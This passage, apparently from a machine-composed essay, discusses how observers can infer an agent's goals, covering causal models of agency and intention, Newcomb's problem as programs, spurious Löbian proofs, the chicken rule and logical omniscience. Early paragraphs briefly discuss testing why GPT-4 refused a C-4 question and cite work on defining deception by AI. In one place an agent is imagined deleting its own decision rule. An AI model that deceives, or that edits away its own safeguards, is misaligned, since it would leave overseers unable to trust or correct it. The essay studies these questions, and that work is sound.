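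On either explanation, the extra sentence changed the wording as well as guaranteeing an outcome, and the disease study shows that wording alone can have a large effect. As a control, an experimenter could add a sentence that names C-4 without changing what the user knows, such as "My neighbour knows how to make C-4." If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal. The ambulance example needs a similar control, perhaps a sentence saying that an ambulance drove past.

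These few demonstrations on one model don't show how often it behaved this way or whether later models do. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition to separate deception from accidental misleading, but counts an outcome as intended if it is the reason an algorithm is built the way it is. That may be sensible for regulating developers, but it would attribute to the blue-shooting robot the goal of the department that built it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists the definition among several rival formal accounts of intention and concludes that the field still has no consensus on one.

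### The choice of variables

*Discovering Agents* accepts that what counts as a decision or a final goal depends on which variables the model contains. If an observer leaves supper out of the model of Nadia's evening, money becomes the last variable her chores affect, and the paper's procedure marks money as her final goal. If the observer includes both supper and hunger, supper may be a means to relieving hunger.

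The goals that a causal model identifies also depend on its level of detail. Many learning systems have two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, the actor's final goal is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's final goal is an accurate prediction. Neither part has reward as its final goal. A coarser model that leaves out the predictions has a single agent whose final goal is reward.

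Kenton and colleagues thought the coarse and detailed models were both accurate but didn't explain why. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains this using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. The coarse model is a valid simplification of the detailed one, so two parts that don't aim at reward can together make up an agent that does.

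*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes more generally that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference that someone has to choose. In some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. This needn't make goals arbitrary. The two models of the actor and critic can both be right because they don't contradict each other. But the model without supper is wrong, because it implies that Nadia will keep following the pay when supper is free, and she won't. An observer who suspects that an apparent final goal is a means can add its result to the model, cut the connection between the two, and see whether the agent still pursues the apparent goal. Observers still can't rule out that someone will later find a further goal behind the one they have identified.

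Two technical objections are harder to answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of degree that needs no mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues note that any variable counts as a perfect agent if its utility is constant, since every policy is then a best policy. They rule out such cases by also requiring that the agent behave differently in at least two situations.

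### Changes that nobody can make

The proof in *Discovering Agents* assumes that an experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and that the agent learns of every change. This is often possible in a computer simulation. It was also easy to arrange for Nadia, because a hostel can give away suppers. But to find out whether a scientist does research for its own sake or for the respect it brings, we would have to convince her that research no longer earned respect, or that she would be respected just as much without it. She would have little reason to believe us, so we would have to rely on changes that happen without our intervention, such as her retirement, or on thought experiments.

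Even a change that someone can make may do more than intended. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), a causal model doesn't make testable claims until someone specifies which real actions count as which interventions. One of its examples is making a language model more honest. Developers could use several training methods, and each might also change other things about the model, so "set honesty to high" doesn't yet describe an experiment. The C-4 example is a small case of the same problem, because typing a sentence was not the same as changing only what the user knew.

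The number of checks is another obstacle. To rule out an outcome as one of several joint reasons, an observer may have to guarantee it together with every combination of the other outcomes. With 20 possible outcomes, there are more than a million combinations. Ward and colleagues admit that they could not check every combination even for CoinRun.

### Outcomes that would happen anyway, and mixed reasons

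Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and smashes it. Billy was waiting with his own rock and would have smashed the bottle if she hadn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this well-known case to show that something can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. The case is also a problem for the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which implies that agents never intend an outcome they believe will happen whatever they do. Under that definition, if Suzy knew that Billy would smash the bottle if she didn't, she didn't throw in order to smash it.

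Perhaps she threw to be the one who smashed it. That outcome does depend on her throw, and it would explain why she threw. But someone who knows Billy is there and throws without thinking about him still seems to be trying to smash the bottle. The definition assumes that agents take account of everything they know, but people often don't.

Ward and colleagues give an example of why it makes sense to exclude outcomes an agent can't affect. A program recommends videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching, though the program can't influence it. On the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible result for it, but on the 2024 definition, it intends the user to watch when its recommendations keep them watching.

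A different difficulty arises when an agent has two reasons for an action. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb, because he would get 100 with it and only 50 without it. By the simple test, which guarantees one outcome at a time, he therefore intended neither death. But if both deaths were guaranteed, he would get 100 without the bomb and have no reason to plant it. Both definitions therefore allow for sets of outcomes, and count anything in a smallest sufficient set as intended.

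The solution works for Louis, but not for Tom, who visited his aunt to cheer her up and also hoped to inherit her house. Suppose each outcome is worth 5 to him and the visit itself is worth -1, for a total of 9. If only one outcome were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 5, so he would still visit. If both were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 10, so he wouldn't. The utility calculation therefore implies that he went for both reasons, but on Davidson's view he may have gone for only one. The calculation can't represent this possibility because it treats everything an agent values as motivating it.

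The behaviour-based version does better here. Suppose Tom learns that his aunt is already in high spirits, though she hasn't yet signed the will. If he then stays at home, cheering her up was his reason for acting. The two versions disagree because Tom is not the perfect agent that the proof of their equivalence requires. One could restore the agreement by giving the house zero utility whenever it doesn't motivate him, but an observer would have to know his reason before choosing that utility.

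Verdicts also depend on which alternatives the observer considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone choosing between two jobs that pay the same. The job he takes will impress his girlfriend, and the other would please his parents. His utilities are 5 for the money, 3 for impressing his girlfriend, 2 for pleasing his parents and −1 for the effort of working.

| Alternative | Value of the job he took | Value of the alternative | With the money guaranteed | With his girlfriend impressed | With both |
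|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 7 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| The other job | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose a man chose one job over another, and over having no job. Compared with having no job, he took it for the money and to impress his girlfriend, because having no job would be as good only if he were guaranteed both anyway. Compared with the other job, he took it only to impress her. Both answers seem right, because the first explains why he works at all and the second why he works there. An observer should therefore settle what else an agent might have done before asking what it was acting for.

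## Say what depends on an action that is already determined

The second-order test uses an outcome rule that gives a result for every action, including those the agent doesn't take. If the agent could only have taken one action, it isn't clear what would make one such rule right and another wrong. This problem arises when the agent and the world around it are both computer programs with no inputs and no random element. Such programs give the same output every time, so the action and the outcome are both fixed, like the millionth digit of π.

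Ordinary logic doesn't settle what depends on an action that is already determined. Suppose Mara opened an office window, and someone later finds it open. "If Mara didn't open it, someone else did" is true, but "If Mara hadn't opened it, someone else would have" may well be false. Tests for goals rely on claims of the second kind, which are called counterfactuals. The "if" of formal logic is weaker than both, because "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Since Mara did open the window, "If Mara didn't open the window, the office burned down" is true in this sense.

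In 2010, several LessWrong contributors tried to explain how an agent can choose when its choice is already determined. Their answer also shows what an observer needs in order to say how an outcome depends on an action.

### Newcomb's problem as two programs

Their main example was Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a standard version. An agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

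Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, so it recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what you should expect if you learned you had taken it, so it recommends taking only the closed box.

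The programmer Vladimir Slepnev turned the problem into two programs in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world program runs the agent program once to make the prediction and again to make the choice. Let A be the agent's output, where 1 means taking only the closed box and 2 means taking both boxes, and let W be the number of dollars the world program pays out. The agent has the source code of both programs and follows three steps.

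1. Search all proofs up to some fixed length for theorems of the form "if A = a, then W = u".
2. Pick the theorem with the largest u.
3. Output the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds "if A = 1, then W = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then W = 1,000". Both follow from the world's code, without any analysis of how the agent works. It outputs 1 and gets the million.

The "if" in these theorems is the weak one, which makes a statement true whenever its condition is false. Because the agent never outputs 2, "if A = 2, then W = 50,000,000" is also true. But the agent can't find a proof of it. If it did, it would output 2 and get $1,000, so it would have proved something false. When the agent proves a payoff for an action that beats all the others, it takes that action, so it must actually receive that payoff. The agent also can't prove two different payoffs for one action, if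 it has room for a few more proof steps. Two payoffs would imply a contradiction, and any payoff follows from a contradiction, including one large enough to beat those of the other actions. The agent therefore compares impossible alternatives without ever finding out that they are impossible.

It matters that the agent relies on proofs and not just on true statements. A reader imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that uses a module to estimate how likely statements about its payoffs are to be true. The module rates it almost certain that the agent will get 1 if it takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent never takes action 1.

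### Working out the dependence

A few weeks later, Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* changed the example so that the prediction comes from a second program, which always gives the same output as the agent but may look nothing like it. A search of the world's code for the agent now finds it only where it makes the choice. The prediction still shouldn't be held fixed when comparing the agent's options, because it always matches the choice.

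| How the prediction is treated | Closed box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at "closed box alone" | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Fixed at "both boxes" | 0 | 1,000 |
| Worked out from the choice | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The first two rows favour taking both boxes. But an agent that can prove the two programs equivalent can also prove what is in the third row, and takes only the closed box. Nesov concludes that a problem shouldn't specify the dependence in advance, because an agent that trusts the specification may overlook part of what its choice determines. The agent should instead infer the dependence from the definitions of itself and the world. He calls the resulting pair of theorems a "moral argument", since proving them justifies an action.

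In the discussion of Slepnev's construction, a commenter also replaced the program that makes the choice, so that the world contains two programs, neither of which is the agent's own code. The agent reasons exactly as before, as long as it can prove that both programs always return the same output as it does.

A goal can be described without mentioning the agent who has it. For example, a voter may want a bill to pass under a rule that refers only to numbered ballots. She can act on that goal once she works out that ballot 4,117 is hers. An observer who looked only for goals that mention the agent would miss it.

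Nesov went on to separate the axioms that define the agent's action from the axioms that define the outcome, with neither set referring to the other. He calls the outcome axioms the agent's preference, and they don't have to describe a program. In *Ambient Decision Theory*, he says that the agent controls which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

To decide, the agent looks for a function F that links the two sets. The agent must be able to prove that F(A) equals the actual outcome, and to find the value of F(a) for every available action a. The second condition excludes a function that gives the actual outcome whatever the action. If two functions met both conditions but disagreed about some action, the agent could derive a contradiction by assuming that it takes that action. So there is only one such function as long as the agent can't derive a contradiction this way. F has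 the same role as the outcome rule *f* in the second-order test, except that the agent has worked out F itself.

On this account, a preference is a definition, not the value it defines. This agent gets 1,000,000 in Newcomb's world, but it would also get 1,000,000 in a world that paid everyone that amount. The agent has something to control only in Newcomb's world, and an observer who recorded only the payment couldn't tell the two worlds apart.

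### When the agent can predict itself

The construction works only if the agent can't prove what it will do. Suppose action 1 yields 500 and action 2 yields 1,000, and the agent has proved that it will take action 2.

1. Since A = 2, it can prove that A is not 1.
2. "If A = 1, then W = 100,000" follows, because its first half is false.
3. A promise of 100,000 beats 1,000, so the agent outputs 1.
4. This contradicts the proof that A = 2.

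A consistent agent with time to complete these steps therefore can't prove which action it will take or know the outcome in advance. If it had proved that W = 1,000, it could combine this with "if A = 1, then W = 500". Action 1 would then imply that W is both 500 and 1,000, and the false promise of 100,000 would follow again.

This argument rules out only promises that are too high, because the agent acts on them and so refutes them. If a promise is too low, the agent avoids the action and never tests the promise.

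### Five dollars or ten

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which Slepnev was trying to make precise. The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows its own code and the world's, and must choose between $5 and $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives x and taking the $10 gives y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

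The reason is Löb's theorem, published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof of it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because taking the $5 does give $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
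4. So if P is provable, P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It leads the agent to avoid the $10, and it is correct only because the agent does so. Every step is valid, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

They admit that the example is slightly unfair, since the agent's code treats the two bills differently. A more even-handed agent could look for any proof about both bills, shortest first, and act on the first one it found. It would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But Slepnev noticed that a small change to the world can reverse this. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof has to account for that calculation. The spurious proof doesn't, so the agent can find it first.

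Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if its length limit is comfortably longer than the genuine proof. It goes through every proof up to the limit before acting, so if it found a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0, it would also find the genuine proof that it pays $10. From the two together, it could derive a payoff for taking the $10 high enough to make it do so. But the world's code doesn't specify how long the limit needs to be.

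### Repairs

Nesov suggested a rule that removes the need for a limit, and Slepnev worked it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a statement has a proof of any length. Before comparing payoffs, the agent uses it to check whether its axioms prove that it won't take some action. If they do, it takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

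The rule works as long as the axioms prove only truths. Suppose they proved that taking the $10 gives $0. They also prove that it gives $10, so they would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Under the rule, the agent would then take it, making that theorem false. So the axioms can prove only the genuine payoff of $10.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that know the order in which they check possible payoffs. He proved that only checking the highest possible payoff first for every action guarantees the best action. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule. He disliked this result because such an agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It might even delete the rule if it could. Later versions written in provability logic do without the rule.

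The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the probability defined, and even a perfect program can be uncertain because its hardware might fail, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that the result still isn't sensible. Suppose an agent always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it expects to be broken if it does, so it keeps turning left.

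Making the agent occasionally try each action at random works better, provided it can't predict when it will do so. But an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire an applicant whose code made it steal regularly.

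Others hoped to identify the genuine implications by the length of their proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 2 yields a reward of 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if the axioms prove that action 1 yields 10.

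Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. The agent would take action 1 only after the axioms had proved that it pays 10, which would amount to proving their own consistency. Gödel showed that only inconsistent axioms of this kind can do that. It therefore follows from the axioms that if the agent takes action 1, they are inconsistent and it gets 0. The chicken rule can't prevent this, because consistent axioms can't prove that the agent won't take action 1.

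### Logical counterfactuals in 2025 and 2026

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed calculation had a different result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein presented logical counterfactuals as a promising research direction, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed them as an open problem four years later. Nobody has since produced an account of them that most researchers accept.

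Philosophers had met the problem in another form. On David Lewis's 1973 theory, every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is true, so these counterfactuals can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. Philosophers who reject this result have tried to build logics in which some of these "counterpossibles" are false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is part of that debate.

Some recent work specifies the dependence by hand. Game theorists usually assume that when one player changes strategy, the others keep theirs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can be wrong when the players' programs are related, and adds a description of how they are related. Two players can then both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if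 both defect. This makes the assumption about how the players' choices are related explicit, but someone still has to choose it.

Löb's theorem can also be useful in that game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that when the program plays a copy of itself, both copies find such a proof and cooperate. The proof is self-fulfilling, like the one that cost the other agent five dollars.

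Newcomb's problem is also still in dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises decision theorists for often using causal diagrams only as informal aids, and proposes structural equations, a standard causal model in statistics, as a common foundation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tries to locate the disagreement. It starts with an imaginary brain lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, where smoking itself is harmless, and finds general agreement that someone who wants to smoke should do so. It then changes the case in three stages: the lesion affects how people decide instead of what they want, then a predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and finally the predictor judges each person separately, as in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem should be able to say at which stage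 the advice changes.

### What an observer has to supply

Slepnev warned that his method explains only how an agent can reason about itself, and that an agent that reasoned about a different agent in the same way would "fail miserably". An observer is in that position. She can run the program and see that it takes only the closed box. Every statement of the form "if it takes both boxes, it gets X" is then true, whatever X is. The chicken rule doesn't help her, because it only prevents the agent's own axioms from proving what the agent will do. Someone who also knows that those axioms prove only truths can work out what it will do.

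But an observer, unlike the agent, can put a different program in the agent's place. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) calls the results of altering a model in this way "raw counterfactuals". She can replace the agent with a program that takes both boxes and run the world again without contradiction, because the replacement is a different program. As Benson-Tilsen notes, this gives the right payoffs when the world responds only to the agent's output.

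The observer still has to decide how much to replace. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, the observer could replace only the program that makes the choice, or the predictor's program as well, and this decision can change the conclusion about the agent's goal. Suppose a woman faces a reversed version, in which the closed box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects her to take both boxes. She takes both and gets $1,001,000. When the experimenter restores the usual rule, she takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

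The second-order test compares what she got with what her old choice would have given her under the new rule. The second amount is counterfactual, and it depends on whether the prediction would have changed with her choice. If it would have, taking both would have given her $1,000, so she adjusted in the right direction and money passes the test. If it would have stayed the same, taking both would have given her $1,001,000, so she seems to have adjusted in the wrong direction, which counts against money as her goal.

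An observer can deal with this without solving Newcomb's problem. As with people who have false beliefs, the outcome rule can represent the effects that the agent expects. The woman presumably thinks the prediction depends on her choice. A man who always takes both boxes because the contents are already settled may want money just as much. To find out how someone thinks of the prediction, the observer could announce that the predictor will toss a coin instead of predicting. The woman should then take both boxes, because she can no longer infer anything about the contents from her choice.

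The same approach works for the agent that takes the $5. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs, so that the $5 bill pays $10 and the $10 bill pays $5, the agent still takes the $5 bill, this time because it finds a genuine proof that the $5 bill pays more. An agent that simply liked $5 bills would also take the $5 bill under both rules. The experimenter can distinguish the two by making the $5 bill pay nothing. No proof can then show that taking it pays more than leaving it, because the agent would take the bill and make the proof false. The agent therefore takes the $10 bill, whereas one that liked $5 bills would still take the $5 bill.

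## Allow for what the agent has not worked out: logical omniscience

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with nothing behind it, then lets her switch to the remaining door. Switching wins whenever her first choice was wrong, which is two times in three. Yet most people given the puzzle keep their first door, usually because they think the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door.

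These people know the rules, and the advantage of swapping follows from the rules. If they believed everything that followed from their beliefs, we would have to conclude that most of them didn't want the car. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including all of mathematics. No person comes close to this, but many models of belief and some inferences about goals assume it.

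### Hintikka's logic of belief

The assumption entered philosophy when philosophers tried to build a formal logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, G. H. von Wright began this work in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the interpretation that logicians have built on since.

Hintikka modelled belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In his model, a person's beliefs rule out some worlds, and she believes whatever is true in all the worlds that remain. Suppose a woman believes that her keys are in her coat or her bag, and that they aren't in her coat. Her keys are in her bag in every remaining world, so she believes that they are in her bag.

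That is reasonable for keys, but the same thing happens however long the reasoning is. If Q follows from P, then Q is true in every world where P is true, so anyone who believes P also believes Q. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so everyone believes all of them, including those nobody has proved.

Hintikka had an answer to this result. *Epistemic Logic*, a set of lecture notes, explains that he took "she knows that P" to mean roughly that P is knowable by her, because denying P would contradict other things she knows. This makes the result much less odd, since someone who denies a theorem has taken a position she can't defend, even if she has never seen the proof. But as the notes point out, the logic then no longer describes what she knows. An observer of her behaviour needs to know which conclusions she has actually reached, because the others don't affect what she does.

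### What the assumption does for an observer

Suppose an experimenter changes how an agent's actions affect some outcome X, and the agent carries on as before. An observer might argue that X is not one of the agent's goals.

1. The agent's beliefs imply that a different action would now produce more X.
2. The agent believes everything that its beliefs imply, so it believes that a different action would produce more X.
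3. Changing its action would cost the agent nothing else that it wants.
4. If the agent wanted X, it would therefore have changed its action.
5. It didn't, so it doesn't want X.

The second step is logical omniscience. Without it, an agent that wants X very much may carry on only because it hasn't worked out that another action would produce more X. Even if we tell the agent about the change, it may not work this out, just as contestants in the Monty Hall problem hear all the rules and still don't see what follows from them.

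An observer needs the assumption of logical omniscience much less when the agent does change its action. If a woman's choices keep following the food as the doors are rearranged, she must have worked out where the food would be, and the observer doesn't have to assume she has worked out anything else. Passing the second-order test is therefore better evidence that something is a goal than failing it is evidence that it isn't.

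The proof in *Discovering Agents* relies on a similar idealisation. It assumes that agents always do what is best for them, and to do that they would have to work out what each change implies.

### Two buttons and a large number

Ines is on a quiz show. The left button pays £100 if 4,294,967,297 is prime, and the right button pays £100 if it is composite (the product of two smaller whole numbers). She has thirty seconds and no calculator.

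She notices that the number is 2³² + 1. She remembers that 2¹ + 1, 2² + 1, 2⁴ + 1, 2⁸ + 1 and 2¹⁶ + 1 are all prime, and this number is the next in the series. She is therefore 90% sure that it is prime and presses the left button. She wins nothing, because the number is 641 times 6,700,417. Pierre de Fermat had trusted the same pattern in the seventeenth century, and Leonhard Euler found the factor 641 almost a hundred years later.

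An observer will reach opposite conclusions about whether Ines was trying to win the £100 depending on what he assumes she believed.

| What the observer assumes | Expected from the left button | Expected from the right button | What her choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines believes every truth of arithmetic | £0 | £100 | She shuns the prize |
| Ines is 90% sure that the number is prime | £90 | £10 | She wants the prize |

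The second-order test doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose the experimenter tells Ines that the buttons have swapped, so the left now pays if the number is composite and the right if it is prime. She moves to the right button. By her own estimate, this raises her expected winnings from £10 to £90, so the hypothesis that she wants money passes the test. But the number is composite in every possible world, so moving costs her £100, and she will move the wrong way every time the buttons swap. To an observer who assumes she knows the number is composite, she will seem to be trying to lose.

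Another contestant, Otto, presses the left button both before and after the swap. If he were omniscient, this would show that he isn't trying to win the money. But perhaps he has no idea whether the number is prime and gives it a 50% chance. Each button is then worth £50 to him under either rule, so he has no reason to switch buttons.

The observer could explain the behaviour of the man whose glass contained petrol by using his own beliefs, but doing the same for Ines requires a different account of what it is to believe something. The man's belief was false, but there is a possible world in which his glass contains gin and tonic, whereas there is none in which 4,294,967,297 is prime. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and so cannot represent Ines's 90%.

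### Goals that are satisfied in the same worlds

Logical omniscience also makes it harder to say exactly what a goal is. In a 1969 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka extended his approach from knowledge and belief to other attitudes. He assumed that attributing any such attitude to a person divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that don't. A desire would then divide the worlds into those where it is satisfied and those where it is not.

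The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed an account in the 1980s that ties belief and desire to behaviour. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. The account suits goal attribution well because it applies to animals that cannot speak and doesn't require them to have sentences in their heads.

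The difficulty is that, on Stalnaker's account, two descriptions that are true in exactly the same worlds describe the same goal. Suppose a gardener lays out a triangular flower bed on flat ground and takes care to make its three sides equal. A triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, so on this account the goal of equal sides is the same as the goal of equal angles, and it makes no sense to ask which she was working towards. The second-order test cannot separate them either, because no experimenter can make a flat triangle with equal sides but unequal angles, or the reverse.

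Yet the question seems to have an answer if the gardener doesn't know the theorem. If she wants equal sides, she will turn down a protractor and ask for a tape measure, but if she wants equal angles, she will take the protractor. A gardener who knows the theorem might use either tool for either purpose. So what an agent hasn't worked out can sometimes help an observer tell which description the agent is acting under.

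Outcomes that follow in only one direction are less of a problem. If Anna wins a race outright, Ben doesn't win it. A logic in which people want everything that follows from what they want implies that Anna wants Ben not to win, even if she has never heard of him. But an observer can check this by watching how Anna runs when Ben is certain not to win, perhaps because he has missed his train. If she runs just as hard as before, she wasn't running to beat Ben.

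Stalnaker gave two explanations of how people can seem not to know some mathematics. One was that they may not know what a sentence says. If a proposition is just a set of worlds, there is only one necessary truth and one necessary falsehood, and Ines doesn't know which of them "4,294,967,297 is prime" expresses. This makes her ignorance an ordinary ignorance of language. But she knows what the digits and the word "prime" mean, and the answer follows from their meanings, so the explanation works only if she has failed to draw a consequence of what she knows about words.

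His other suggestion was that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and don't always combine them. This fits the people in Tversky and Kahneman's study who didn't add up their two gambles, but it doesn't fit Ines, since each compartment would still contain all of arithmetic. An observer who can draw the compartments wherever he likes can excuse almost any failure to combine two beliefs, so he needs independent evidence of where the compartments are.

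### Agents and observers who know too much

The observer is also limited in what he can work out. *To What Degree Do We Have Goals?*, an essay on LessWrong, considers the computer player in the strategy game *Civilization IV*. Even with the program's code in front of him, the writer could not work out its next move by hand in a reasonable time. But he predicts it quite well by supposing that it wants to win. He expects it to attack a city he leaves undefended on the border, and to train pikemen if he builds an army with too many mounted units.

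An observer who could instantly work out what the code does would not need the supposition. The commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* who explains decisions by how outcomes depend on them makes this connection too. They think logical omniscience would make the proposal unusable, and that even knowing what the agent actually does would be enough, because the action would no longer need explaining. They count this in the proposal's favour but admit that it is the confusing part.

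Another reader asked whether anyone could see such a dependence from outside. The commenter first answered that a dependence is determined by what someone could infer about one fact by learning more about the other, "to the best of agent's ability", but withdrew this because it had missed the reader's point. The answer still suggests that an observer should use the inferences the agent can make, and Ines can't infer the factor 641.

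Omniscience would also cause trouble for some agents. In the discussion of *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, one reader explained why an agent's axioms can prove what the agent will do. If the agent is a program, its run is a finite series of steps, and each step can become a line in a proof. An agent that knew its own code and drew every conclusion from it would therefore know its own action. If it chose by comparing proofs, it would face the same false promises as Slepnev's agent.

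The argument against X requires only that the agent work out how much X each action would produce. The agent can do that without first working out which action it will take, so the argument doesn't depend on this extreme kind of omniscience.

### Adding impossible worlds

Hintikka himself later proposed allowing impossible worlds that look possible to someone who hasn't thought hard enough about them. Ines's beliefs can then leave open a world where 4,294,967,297 is prime and the left button pays. We can also distinguish the gardener's goal of equal sides from the goal of equal angles, because her flower bed has equal sides but unequal angles in some impossible world.

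If there is no limit on which worlds we can add to those an agent's beliefs leave open, no behaviour can count against any goal. Suppose a man reads that the left button never pays and the right one always does, then presses the left. We could still say that he wants the money and that his beliefs leave open a world where a button that never pays is about to pay.

So the contradiction in an impossible world has to be hard to find, and a natural measure of the difficulty is the number of steps it takes to find it. Someone who divides Ines's number by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes will find that 641 divides it on the 116th try, so it takes 116 steps to rule out a world where the number is prime. It takes at most one step to rule out a world where a button both pays and never pays.

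The limit has to apply to the total amount of reasoning the agent does. An agent that always drew any conclusion a single step away would eventually draw every consequence, because each new conclusion would bring others within reach. An observer also has to set the limit before seeing the choice he wants to explain. Otherwise he can call any contradiction too deep for the agent to have noticed.

### Kosoy's two sets of probabilities

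Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, uses impossible worlds in a proposal for inferring an agent's utility function. She gives the agent one set of probabilities, which includes its uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and gives a logically omniscient reasoner a separate set.

Let p be the agent's own probabilities and p\* the omniscient ones. The agent's list of outcomes includes some impossible ones, to which p\* gives no probability. The observer looks for a utility function U over the whole list, such that the agent's policy gives the highest expected utility:

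E[U], calculated with p.

He then keeps only the part of U that concerns possible outcomes. He uses p to explain what the agent did, and p\* to find which of the outcomes it was aiming at are possible.

Kosoy's example is a patient who starts out 90% sure that homeopathic pills work better than conventional ones. A controlled trial then favours the conventional pill. When the patient has no time to think, he doesn't see that the trial is relevant and takes the homeopathic pill. When he has time, he realises that the trial shows which pill works, and takes the conventional one.

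Suppose he has time to think on only one occasion in ten, so he takes nine homeopathic pills for every conventional one. An observer who merely counted the pills might wrongly conclude that he likes homeopathic ones. In Kosoy's model, the trial cannot favour one pill while the other works better. (She notes that in reality this would be merely unlikely.) His hurried choices are mostly aimed at that impossible outcome, so they are weak evidence about the part of U that the observer keeps. His considered choices are stronger evidence, and they show that he wants whichever pill works.

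The method gives the correct result for Ines if she would press the right button after a couple of hours with a pencil. But the observer can learn very little from one press alone, because it fits two women equally well: one who wants the £100 and is 90% sure that the number is prime, and one who would pay £100 to avoid winning and is only 10% sure. For the second woman, the left button has an expected value of −£10 and the right one −£90.

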